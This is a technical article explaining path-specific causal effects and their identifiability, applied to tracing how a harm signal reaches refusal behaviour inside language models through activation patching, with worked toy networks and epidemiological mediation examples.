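# Isolating single computational routes in language models with path-specific effects

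## Language models as graphs of computations

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of it studies language models, the networks behind chat assistants, and much of it is about causes. Suppose someone asks a chat model for help with something dangerous. A signal inside the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the model refuses. Researchers may then ask whether the signal caused the refusal and, if so, whether it went directly to whatever part of the model produces refusals, through an intermediate step, or through several channels at once.

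It is quite possible that a model's internal signal of harm had nothing to do with its refusal. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, contrast a refusal that runs through a concept of toxicity with one that runs through a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group. A model that relies on the concept of toxicity is much more likely to behave well on new requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found distinct internal representations for recognising harm and for refusing. Testing whether a refusal runs through a particular route means measuring a path-specific effect, which is the part of a cause's influence that travels along a chosen route through a causal graph. For a language model, that graph comes from the model's own arithmetic.

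### From text to a score

Before a language model processes text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After the lone token "N", GPT-2 gives high scores to common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability, so some part of the model has carried information about the earlier name forward to the last position.

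Most current language models are transformers, which interpretability researchers mostly describe in the terms set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding. It then applies a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), each containing a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

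Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector with "key" vectors from that position and every earlier one. It converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the "values". How the head weights positions is separate from what it copies from them. The "Nathan" behaviour needs at least two heads working in sequence. An early head writes, at the position of "athan", the information that "N" came just before. A later head, at the final "N", uses that information to attend to "athan" and copies it forward as the prediction.

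An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. The nonlinear function is important for studying routes. Because of it, the effect of changing two inputs together may not equal the sum of the effects of changing each one separately.

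Each attention head and MLP adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which has one vector per token position. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any depth as the token embeddings plus the outputs of every head and MLP so far. A later component takes its input from this sum, so it can use what a component forty layers earlier wrote there. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, where what one layer adds stays until another layer subtracts it.

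After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Someone who studies refusal usually wants a single number instead of many thousands of logits. One natural choice is the logit of a token that tends to open a refusal minus the logit of a token that tends to open a helpful answer. We call any such number a refusal score.

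Layer normalisation and parallel residual streams complicate this picture. Layer normalisation rescales the vector in the stream before a component reads it. Barez and colleagues leave it out of their equations on the grounds that, for a fixed input, it is nearly a linear operation with one scale factor. That is reasonable for describing a single run, but less so when someone changes values inside the run, because the scale factor depends on everything in the stream and will change too. Some new models also carry several residual streams in parallel, with learned mixing between them. *GHC* (2026) lists large language models that have adopted a simplified form of this design, known as hyper-connections, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly. Extra streams add connections, but information still flows only from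 earlier components to later ones.

### Signals as directions

A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given prompt. Together they form a vector, which is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for a signal such as "this request is harmful" in directions in this space rather than in single neurons. If harmful prompts tend to land further along some line in the space than harmless ones, a prompt's position along that line measures the signal.

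A common way to find a direction is to take the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) obtains a refusal direction this way from requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers.

A direction found this way is only known to correlate with the concept. Even if a researcher can read a harm signal from the residual stream, later components may not use it. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects the behaviour associated with it. They add that a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal, and that some representations are nonlinear.

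### One run as a graph

A forward pass is a single run of the model on a fixed text. Each step depends only on earlier steps, so a directed acyclic graph can represent the computation. The nodes are components of the computation, and each directed edge carries one component's output to another. The graph is acyclic because following the edges never leads back to the starting node. A route is a chain of edges from a cause to an output. When the model generates a long answer, it appends each new token and runs again on the longer text, which makes the graph larger but adds no loops.

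The residual stream makes this graph very dense. Because the contributions add, as Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the output of any component can influence any component downstream, and there are edges between layers far apart. A tiny case from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows what follows. Take two blocks, f₀ and f₁, each of which reads the stream and adds its output back. The whole computation is

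G(x) = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x)).

The input x reaches the output by four routes: bypassing both blocks, through f₀ alone, through f₁ alone, and through f₀ and then f₁. A route either goes through a block or bypasses it, so n blocks in a row give 2ⁿ routes. A fairly small model with 26 layers has 52 such blocks, counting each layer's attention heads together as one block. That gives 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, routes at a single token position.

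The formula has only three terms for its four routes, because both routes through f₁ share the term f₁(x + f₀(x)). Unless f₁ is linear, this term can't be split into a part due to x and a part due to f₀(x). Elhage and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer without MLPs can be expanded into a sum with one term per route if the attention weights are treated as fixed. The term for the route that skips the attention layer can do little more than continue common pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". An ordinary language model can't be expanded this way because it has MLPs.

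The number of nodes in the graph depends partly on the researcher, who can treat a whole layer, an attention head, a head at one token position, a neuron, or a direction in the residual stream as a node. The five modest-sized models that Li and Subramani study have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if the nodes are heads and whole MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are MLP neurons. All of a model's graphs describe the same arithmetic. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the operations that turn a detailed graph into a coarser one. One can merge several nodes into one, or drop a node and connect its inputs directly to the nodes it fed, and either operation can hide a route that was visible in the detailed graph.

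### Changing one value

Mueller and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal dependence, on which the refusal depends on the harm signal if the refusal would have occurred with the signal but not without it. At least one of these two conditions is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in circumstances that did not occur, so watching the graph run will not settle whether the signal caused the refusal.

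Researchers can rerun a neural network as often as they like, so counterfactuals are easier to obtain than in medicine or economics, where the same case cannot be repeated. An intervention, as Geiger and colleagues define it, replaces a node's usual rule with a fixed value and leaves every other rule unchanged. The computer then recalculates everything downstream. Researchers know the equations, can set any internal number exactly, and do not have to account for unmeasured influences.

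Researchers can replace a node's value with zero or with the value the same node takes on another prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally prefer the second option, partly because zeroing disturbs every kind of information the node carries and partly because it tends to push the model further from states it normally enters. The base input is the prompt on which the model runs, and the source input is the prompt that supplies the replacement value. Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, means running the model on the base input with chosen nodes set to their source values.

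Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the procedure with the base input "The Colosseum is in", which a capable model continues with "Rome", and the source input "The Louvre is in".

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one node, say the output of one MLP, with the saved value.
3. Compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the unpatched run.
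4. Repeat for the other nodes of interest.

If overwriting a node moves the answer towards "Paris", that node carries information about which landmark is in question. The result doesn't show how the model detects that the sentence is in English, because both prompts are in English and the patch doesn't change that information. With an Italian sentence about the Colosseum as the source input, the same procedure would pick out nodes that track the language. A patching result depends on the difference between two particular inputs, so general claims require many pairs.

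When the node is a direction rather than a whole component, the patch replaces only the part of the base activation along that direction with the corresponding part of the source activation. For a unit vector φ, a base activation h and a source activation h′, the patched activation is h + (φ·h′ − φ·h)φ.

Patching a single node can make a model refuse a harmless request. *Refusal mechanisms* describes early experiments on Meta's model Llama-2-7b-chat. In one, the base input was a request for a pie recipe, and the experimenters patched the residual stream at layer 9 and at one token position, an opening bracket with no evident connection to harm. The model refused, explaining that it could not give instructions for a pie "or any other harmful or illegal item". The value at that node was therefore enough to cause a refusal, at least in this run, but the experiment doesn't show which later components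 used the value or in what order.

### An example network

A network with four nodes is enough to show the difficulty numerically. The one below is invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

- H is the harm signal, 0 for a harmless request and 1 for a harmful one.
- W is an intermediate node that copies the signal: W = H.
- R is the refusal writer, which draws on both: R = 2W + H.
- Y is the refusal score: Y = R + W + R·W.

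The product R·W plays the part of the nonlinear steps in a transformer. It adds to the score only when R and W are both active. H has no edge of its own to Y, which leaves three routes from the signal to the score:

- H→W→R→Y, the target route, on which the intermediate node passes the signal to the refusal writer;
- H→R→Y, on which the refusal writer gets the signal directly;
- H→W→Y, on which the intermediate node affects the score without the refusal writer.

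Let the base input be a harmless request and the source input a harmful one.

| Node | Base input | Source input |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 1 |
| W | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 2·1 + 1 = 3 |
| Y | 0 | 3 + 1 + 3·1 = 7 |

The total effect of a cause is the change in the output when the cause changes and all its consequences follow. Here it is 7 − 0 = 7. For a real model, one would average over many pairs of prompts, and the prompts in each pair would differ in more than the harm signal.

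Drawing the network in more or less detail changes the routes but not the total effect. If we drop W, the equations become R = 3H and Y = R + H + R·H. The score still goes from 0 to 7, but only two routes remain, H→R→Y and H→Y, and H→R→Y now covers both ways the signal used to reach the refusal writer. A claim that the signal acts through W can therefore be right or wrong only in a graph that includes W.

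Suppose we patch one node at a time in the base run. Setting W to its source value of 1, with H still at 0, makes R equal to 2 and the refusal score 2 + 1 + 2·1 = 5. Setting only R to its source value of 3 leaves W at 0 and makes the score 3. Each patch shows that the patched node can raise the score, but neither isolates the effect of the target route, which runs through both nodes. The 5 includes W's direct effect on the score, and the 3 includes H's direct effect on R.

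## What a path-specific effect is

Patching one node at a time mixes the effects of different routes, a problem epidemiologists have long faced too. For example, smoking causes heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure, and an epidemiologist may want to know how much of the harm comes through that route. A variable that passes on part of a cause's influence, as blood pressure does here, is called a mediator. The influence that goes through the mediator is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect.

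*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that the most common way of estimating direct effects, adjusting statistically for the mediator, can be biased. It also defined the direct effect in a way that works for nonlinear systems. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) used that definition under a new name and extended the idea from mediators to any chosen set of routes.

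### Constant values and natural values

The simplest way to find a direct effect is to change the cause while holding the mediator constant. Epidemiologists call the result the controlled direct effect, and there is one for each value the mediator can take. In the example network, with W as the mediator and held at 0, switching H from 0 to 1 raises R from 0 to 1 and the refusal score from 0 to 1. With W held at 1, the same switch raises R from 2 to 3 and the score from 5 to 7. So the controlled direct effect on the score is 1 or 2, depending on the value of W. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, point out that the effect can even be zero at one value of the mediator and nonzero at another.

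Pearl's alternative is to keep the mediator at the value it would have had without the treatment. He imagines a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. One patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. At a fixed, nonzero dose of aspirin, the drug has an effect, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is nonzero. Without the drug, the patient would have taken no aspirin, and the drug does nothing without aspirin, so the natural direct effect is zero.

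These numbers have different uses. Someone deciding whether patients should take aspirin alongside the drug needs the controlled effects. A manufacturer hoping to stop the drug from causing headaches needs the natural effect, because patients on the improved drug would take as much aspirin as they now take without the drug, and that amount varies from person to person. In a language model, a researcher can similarly hold a node constant by setting it to zero on every prompt, or give it its natural value, which is its value on the particular base prompt.

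Indirect effects have no controlled version. An edge that runs straight from the cause to the outcome has no node on it to hold constant, so no choice of constants can block that edge while the mediator varies. Pearl instead leaves the cause unchanged and varies only the mediator. To find the drug's indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken with it. Any change in the patient's health then comes from the aspirin.

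### Nested counterfactuals

The patient in this last experiment is off the drug as far as the disease is concerned and on it as far as aspirin is concerned. Write Y(a, m) for the value of the output Y when the cause A is a and the mediator M is m, and write M(a′) for the value of the mediator when the cause is a′. Putting the second inside the first gives the nested counterfactual

Y(a, M(a′)),

which one can read aloud as "the value Y would have if A were a, and M were whatever it would have been if A had been a′".

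*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) explains the notation with a trial in which 1,249 unemployed people were invited to job-search workshops and 552 received a booklet of tips. The outcome is depression, and the mediator is whether the person finds work. Y(workshop, M(booklet)) is how depressed someone would be after the workshop invitation, but with the employment status they would have had after the booklet. Only people whose employment would have been the same either way are ever in that state. When a and a′ are equal, Y(a, M(a′)) reduces to the ordinary counterfactual Y(a).

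With 0 for the baseline and 1 for the changed cause, the two effects are

- direct: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0));
- indirect: Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

*Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014) gives a quick way to read such differences, which is that an edge is deactivated if the cause has the same setting for that edge in both terms. In the second line, the setting for the direct edge from the cause to the output is 0 in both terms, and only the setting for the edge into the mediator changes.

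In the example network, with W as the mediator, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 5, the score from patching W in the base run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) treats activation patching in transformers as a calculation of indirect effects. It adds that the residual stream gives every component a bypass, and that an attention head's bypass includes the other heads in its layer.

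The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl uses it for the indirect effect above, which starts from the baseline and equals 5 in the example network. Steen and Vansteelandt use it for Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), which starts from the changed cause and measures what is lost when the mediator goes back to its baseline value. In the example network, that is 7 − 1 = 6. Two older terms avoid the ambiguity by calling the first the pure indirect effect and the second the total indirect effect.

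### Choosing edges instead of a mediator

A mediator divides the routes into those that go through it and those that do not. This division cannot isolate the target route H→W→R→Y, because one of the other two routes also goes through W and the second also goes through R.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses a definition from Pearl's 2001 work that allows any selection of edges. Its example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and both medicines may affect survival. Suppose a researcher suspects that antibiotics and AZT interact badly. The researcher could ask how AZT would affect survival if the antibiotics acted on survival as though the patient had never taken AZT, and compare the answer with AZT's total effect. The effect in this question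 excludes one edge in the middle of the graph, so it is neither a direct nor an indirect effect of AZT. Avin and colleagues call that edge blocked, but it stays in the graph and carries its baseline value.

The definition takes four steps.

1. Choose the effect subgraph g, which is the set of edges that make up the routes of interest.
2. Set the cause to its baseline value and record the value of every node.
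3. Rewrite the rule for each node. Inputs that arrive along edges in g can still vary, and inputs that arrive along any other edge become constants, equal to their recorded values.
4. In the rewritten network, switch the cause from its baseline value to the new one. The change in the output is the path-specific effect.

In symbols, if fᵢ is the rule for node i, the rewritten rule is

fᵢᵍ(inputs in g) = fᵢ(inputs in g, baseline values of the other inputs).

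For the target route, g contains H→W, W→R and R→Y. That leaves H→R and W→Y outside, and each carries its baseline value of 0. The rewritten network is

- W = H
- R = 2W + 0 = 2W
- Y = R + 0 + R·0 = R

Setting H to 1 now gives W = 1, R = 2 and Y = 2, so the effect of the target route is 2. Pearl derives the same kind of expression for a graph of the same shape. For this network it is Y(W(0), R(0, W(1))), where Y's arguments are W and R, in that order, and R's are H and W. The expression uses both W's value for a harmless request and its value for a harmful one. R is 2 here, but it is 0 in the ordinary harmless run and 3 in the ordinary harmful run, so copying its value from the harmful run can't give the right answer.

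The other two routes work the same way.

| Route | H into R | W into R | R | W into Y | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H→W→R→Y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| H→R→Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H→W→Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These effects sum to 4, while the total effect of H is 7. The missing 3 comes from the product R·W, which is zero when only one route is active.

Blocking different sets of edges sometimes gives the same effect. To isolate H→R→Y, the definition blocks H→W, W→R and W→Y, but blocking H→W alone is enough, because W then stays at 0 for everything downstream. Avin and colleagues prove two general rules for such simplifications. The first unblocks an edge if every route through it is already blocked further upstream. The second applies when all the edges leaving a node are blocked, and moves the block to the edges entering that node. Neither rule simplifies the blocks for the target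 route, H→W→R→Y, because W→Y has to be blocked while W→R stays open, and blocking H→W would block the target route too.

### Nodes, edges, routes and sets of routes

Saying that a signal acts "through" a component can refer to several different quantities. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) orders the corresponding interventions by generality. A node intervention gives a node one value for everything downstream. An edge intervention can give the same node different values along different outgoing edges. A path intervention sets the cause to a value only for its effect along a particular route.

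They give nicotine-free cigarettes as an example of an edge intervention in the physical world. If smoking damaged the heart only through nicotine, switching to these cigarettes would have the same effect on the heart as quitting, though the person would still be a smoker in every other respect.

In the example network, starting each time from the harmless request:

- The effect through the node W is 5. It covers both routes that pass through W, along with the interaction between them.
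- The effect of the edge W→R is 2, the same as for the target route, because no other route uses that edge. The edge R→Y lies on two routes, and its effect is 3.
- The effect of the single route H→W→Y is 1.
- The effect of the set containing H→R→Y and H→W→Y is 3. R is 1 and W reaches Y as 1, so the score is 1 + 1 + 1·1. The separate effects of these two routes sum to only 2.

The effect of an edge is the effect of a single route only when no other route uses that edge. This is easy to arrange in a network with four nodes. In a transformer, the residual stream connects each component to every later one, so an edge between two attention heads in the middle layers normally lies on a great many routes.

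Choosing edges can also be less precise than choosing routes. Suppose one route passes through C, B and E, and another through D, B and F. An effect subgraph that contains both routes also contains the two crossovers, from C through B to F and from D through B to E. Under the 2005 definition, B has a single value in the rewritten network, computed from both C and D, and sends it to both E and F. A path intervention can exclude the crossovers by computing one version of B for E and another for F. The example network has no such crossing, so any set of its routes corresponds to a set of edges.

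### What the definition takes as given

A path-specific effect depends on the graph. In the coarser graph of the example network, which omits W, the effect of H→R→Y is 3 instead of 1.

The graph also has to do more than predict the right outputs. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) illustrates this with the distributive law. One network might compute x(y + z), while another computes xy and xz separately and then adds them. No experiment that sets x, y and z as whole nodes can distinguish the two. But in the second network x has two outgoing edges, and changing x along only one of them alters one product but not the other. The first network has no corresponding change. A language model's arithmetic is known, which removes much of the doubt about which graph is right.

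The definition also needs a baseline input, which supplies the starting value of the cause and the values on all the blocked edges. Swapping the base and source inputs can therefore change the size of the effect as well as its sign. The target route raises the score by 2 when the harmless request is the baseline, but lowers it by 4, from 7 to 3, when the harmful request is the baseline.

Finally, a researcher has to choose the contrast, meaning the two quantities to compare. Pearl subtracts one output from the other and notes that a ratio would also be possible, though not in the example network, where the baseline score is 0. A researcher can also choose how to set the routes outside g during the comparison. The 2005 definition keeps them all at baseline. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes another convention, in which every route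 starts at one setting of the cause and the routes switch to the other setting one at a time. Each route's effect is the change at its own step, so the effects always sum to the total. Suppose every route in the example network starts at the harmful setting, and H→W→Y switches first, the target route second and H→R→Y last. The score drops by 4, 2 and 1. These drops sum to 7, but H→W→Y now has an effect of 4 instead of 1. If the target route had switched first, its drop would have been 4 instead of 2.

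## When experiments cannot reveal a path-specific effect

Calculating the target route's effect of 2 required the value of W for both a harmless request and a harmful request. In a clinical trial, each patient receives one treatment, and the trial records the mediator and the outcome only under that treatment, so it never provides both values for the same patient. Enrolling more patients does not help, because each of them also receives only one treatment.

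A trial that assigns the treatment at random reveals the mediator's distribution, meaning how often it takes each value, both with the treatment (from the treated group) and without it (from the control group). An effect is identifiable if the available distributions, together with the stated assumptions, fix its value. Avin and colleagues require that the distributions determine the effect in every model with the given causal graph. Researchers can therefore show that an effect is not identifiable by finding two models with the same graph and the same distributions but different values of the effect.

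They also assume that a researcher can set any group of nodes to any values, as often as necessary, and so knows every distribution that such experiments can produce. When they find that experiments cannot reveal an effect, the reason is therefore not small samples, or experiments that would be too expensive or unethical to run.

### The recanting witness criterion

Take a treatment A, an outcome Y and a chosen set of routes π between them. As Steen and Vansteelandt state the criterion, a node L is a recanting witness for π if

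- A has an edge to L,
- at least one route that starts with A→L and ends at Y belongs to π, and
- at least one other route that starts with A→L and ends at Y does not.

L is called a recanting witness, after a witness who withdraws earlier testimony in court. It would have to take its value under one treatment for the routes in π and its value under the other treatment for all other routes.

Avin and colleagues proved that a recanting witness always makes the effect non-identifiable. If there is no recanting witness, the effect is identifiable provided that the graph has no hidden variables and the errors are independent. A node's error stands for all the background influences on that node, such as whatever makes one patient more prone to pneumonia than another. Errors are independent when those of different nodes are statistically unrelated.

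For the target route H→W→R→Y, W is a recanting witness because the unchosen route H→W→Y starts with the same edge. W is also a recanting witness if we choose only H→W→Y. The route H→R→Y has no recanting witness, since no other route starts with H→R. There is also none if we choose both routes through W. In a population where each unit has only one value of H, researchers could therefore measure the joint effect of the two routes through W, but not the effect of each route separately.

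Whether experiments can reveal a path-specific effect can depend on a single edge. In the AZT example, the question was how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use were what it would have been without AZT. Pneumonia is a recanting witness for this effect because it affects survival both directly and by leading patients to take antibiotics. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers in Avin and colleagues' graph.

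### Two models with identical experiments

A variant of the example network shows why a recanting witness prevents identification. The variant has the same graph but different rules, and it now includes randomness.

- W is a fair coin, 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- R copies W.
- Y is 1 if R and W differ, and 0 if they match.

R ignores H. The graph allows this because the edge between them permits an influence without guaranteeing one. We can build two models that differ only in how H acts on W. In model A, H has no effect on W. In model B, switching H turns each unit's coin over, so a unit with W = 0 under H = 0 would have W = 1 under H = 1, and vice versa.

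Every experiment gives the same results in both models.

- Setting H to either value leaves W a fair coin, because a fair coin is still fair after someone turns it over. R matches W, so Y is always 0.
- Setting W makes R match it, so Y is again 0.
- Setting R leaves W a fair coin, so Y is 1 half the time.
- Setting both W and R makes Y equal to 1 if the two chosen values differ.

Setting H at the same time as W or R doesn't change this. But the effect of the target route depends on the nested counterfactual Y(W(0), R(0, W(1))), which differs between the models.

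| Model | Unit's coin | W(0) | W(1) | R(0, W(1)) | Y(W(0), R(0, W(1))) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline outcome is 0 for every unit, so the effect of the target route is 0 in model A and 1 in model B. Because Y can only be 0 or 1, this is the largest possible disagreement. Observing the same unit under both values of H would show which model is correct. This is impossible with patients but may be possible with a neural network.

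The same ambiguity arises in ordinary trials. Suppose half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half the patients not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent the recovery of everyone who would have got better without it. Avin and colleagues trace the whole problem to this case. They prove that even the full set of experiments does not identify the probability that a node would take one particular value under one setting of its parent and another particular value under a different setting.

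### Where the derivation stops

Steen and Vansteelandt show where the algebra breaks down. Start with a single mediator M and no other nodes between the treatment and the outcome. The distribution of the nested counterfactual is a sum over the values the mediator can take:

P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σₘ P(Y(a, m) = y, M(a′) = m).

If the errors of M and Y are independent, each joint probability splits into a product, and the sum becomes

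Σₘ p(y | a, m) · p(m | a′).

Both factors are now easy to estimate. The first comes from the people who received treatment a, the second from those who received a′.

Now add a node L that the treatment affects and that in turn affects both M and Y. In the job-search trial, L could be a person's sense of self-efficacy. The workshops may raise it, and higher self-efficacy may help people find work and also make them less depressed whether or not they find any. M now depends on L(a′), while Y depends on L(a). The two are independent only for people with the same pair of values of L, so the sum has to run over both:

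P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σ P(L(a) = l, L(a′) = l′) · p(m | a′, l′) · p(y | a, l, m),

where the sum covers all values of l, l′ and m. The last two factors still come from the trial. The first is the joint distribution of self-efficacy with the workshops and self-efficacy without them, and nobody has both values for any participant.

In the coin models, W corresponds to L. The pair (W(0), W(1)) is (0, 0) or (1, 1) with probability ½ each in model A, and (0, 1) or (1, 0) with probability ½ each in model B. The separate distributions of W(0) and W(1) are the same in both models. A researcher who assumed that W(0) and W(1) were independent would assign probability ¼ to each of the four pairs and calculate an effect of ½, which is wrong in both models.

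Comparing people with the same level of self-efficacy, as one would with age or income, is not enough, because it forces l and l′ to be equal. This blocks the route from the workshops through self-efficacy to employment, which is part of the effect in question. The trial's investigators adjusted only for covariates that they had measured before assigning people to groups, such as earlier depression and financial strain. Unlike self-efficacy, which the workshops could well have changed, these were already fixed when the workshops began.

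### One value for each edge

The criterion has an equivalent form that is easier to check once the nested counterfactual is written out. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, call a nested counterfactual edge inconsistent if it contains the same node under two different settings of the treatment. The expression for the target route, Y(W(0), R(0, W(1))), is edge inconsistent because it contains both W(0) and W(1), which would require the edge H→W to carry both 0 and 1. The expression for H→R→Y, Y(W(0), R(1, W(0))), is edge consistent because H→W carries only 0 and H→R carries only 1.

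With no hidden variables and independent errors, every edge-consistent counterfactual has a simple formula. One multiplies together the probability of each node given its parents, and for each edge leaving the treatment one uses the value that this edge carries. For H→R→Y the result is

Σ p(y | w, r) · p(r | H = 1, w) · p(w | H = 0),

summed over w and r. Each factor involves at most one value of H, so a randomised trial can supply it. In the original example network, w is 0 and r is 1, which gives a score of 1, the same as before.

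Avin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by moving blocks around the graph. They show that every identifiable path-specific effect equals one in which every blocked edge starts at the treatment. The target route's block on W→Y cannot be moved back to the treatment, so the route's effect is not identifiable.

Hidden variables can make a path-specific effect unidentifiable even when no node is a recanting witness. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) describes genetic variants on chromosome 15 that increase both smoking and the risk of lung cancer. Suppose that an unmeasured trait also influences both smoking and cancer. The graph has no recanting witness, because the only two routes from the variants to cancer, one through smoking and one direct, start with different edges. But we cannot identify how much of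 the added risk comes from the added smoking, because the hidden trait links smoking and cancer, the two variables on which the variants act directly.

Shpitser's extension replaces the single node with a district, a set of measured nodes connected by hidden common causes, directly or in a chain. The district includes only nodes that affect the outcome without going back through the treatment. It is a recanting district for π if the treatment has an edge into it that begins a route in π and an edge into it, possibly the same one, that begins a route outside π. In the smoking example, smoking and cancer form a recanting district. For models with independent errors, including errors in the hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting district and the total effect is identifiable.

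Measuring more variables can split a district. If researchers measure the trait that influences both smoking and cancer, and the variants do not affect that trait, smoking and cancer fall into separate districts. Steen and Vansteelandt describe another remedy, which works even if the common cause of the mediator and the outcome is unmeasured. It requires a measured node L that carries the treatment's whole effect on the mediator and affects the outcome only through the mediator. The treatment then no longer enters the district through the mediator, and the nested counterfactual has the distribution Σ p(y | a, l) · p(l | a′), summed over l.

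### Assumptions across worlds

Even with a single mediator and no recanting witness, the derivation relied on an assumption that no experiment can check, namely that Y(a, m), the outcome under one treatment, is independent of M(a′), the mediator under the other. This is called a cross-world assumption because the two quantities belong to situations that cannot both occur.

A second invented case shows how it can fail. Each person has two hidden fair coins.

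- Without the treatment, the mediator equals the first coin and the outcome is 0.
- With the treatment, the mediator equals the second coin, and the outcome is 1 if the mediator matches the first coin.

Among treated people, the outcome is 1 half the time, whatever value the mediator has and whether or not a researcher sets it. The results would be the same if the outcome under treatment were a third coin, unrelated to anything else. But the natural direct effect differs between the two models. To find it, we give the treatment and keep the mediator at its untreated value, which is the first coin. In the two-coin model, the match is then certain and the effect is 1. In the model with a third coin, the effect is ½. The single-mediator formula gives ½ for both models.

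The first coin affects both the mediator and the outcome, but never under the same treatment, so neither group in a trial shows confounding. Shpitser describes the cross-world assumption as ruling out unobserved confounding between variables in different counterfactual situations. He adds that the assumption is needed even if researchers randomise the treatment in one study and the mediator in another.

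Models with independent errors exclude the two-coin case, because the first coin would be part of the errors of two nodes. Robins and Richardson objected to including such a strong assumption in the definition of a causal model. They contrasted these models with a weaker class, due to Robins, which assumes independence only among quantities that could occur together under one consistent set of interventions. Steen and Vansteelandt call the two classes "multiple worlds" and "single world" models, respectively. The two-coin case satisfies the weaker assumptions, so under them natural direct and indirect effects are not identifiable in general, even in a graph with three nodes. Malinsky and colleagues note that an effect with a recanting witness is not identifiable in either class.

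The stronger models' assumption of independent errors is natural if each node is a separate mechanism with its own disturbances, and the two-coin case then looks contrived. But mediators in medicine and psychology are rarely separate mechanisms in this sense. People differ in many unmeasured ways, and a trait that matters for employment under one treatment may matter for depression under another.

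One reply to the dispute is to replace the cross-world question with an experiment. Malinsky and colleagues illustrate this with nicotine-free cigarettes, an example that goes back to Pearl. Suppose that nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the rest of the smoke affects it only in other ways. Researchers could then assign nicotine and the rest of the smoke separately, and the direct effect of smoking would be the ordinary effect of nicotine-free cigarettes. Nobody would need to imagine a person who both smokes and does not smoke. Effects defined by assigning the parts of a treatment separately are often called separable effects.

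In the graph, the treatment A gets one copy for each edge that leaves it. The copies normally agree with A, but an experimenter can set them to different values. Malinsky and colleagues prove that every edge-consistent counterfactual equals an ordinary intervention on these copies, with the same formula as before. A trial could now check consequences of an assumption that was previously untestable. In the two-coin case, a trial could switch on the part of the treatment that acts on the outcome without switching on the part that acts on the mediator. The outcome would then be 1 for everyone under the two-coin model and for half the participants under its rival.

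This works only if the treatment has such parts and each part acts only along its own edge. If nicotine also damaged the heart without raising blood pressure, an experiment with nicotine-free cigarettes would measure a different effect. Splitting the treatment also doesn't solve the problem of a recanting witness. In the coin models, separate copies of H would let a researcher control H→W and H→R independently, but W would still pass a single value to both R and Y. The researcher would have to split W itself, and it is hard to say what that would mean when W is pneumonia or self-efficacy.

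### Replacing the witness with a random draw

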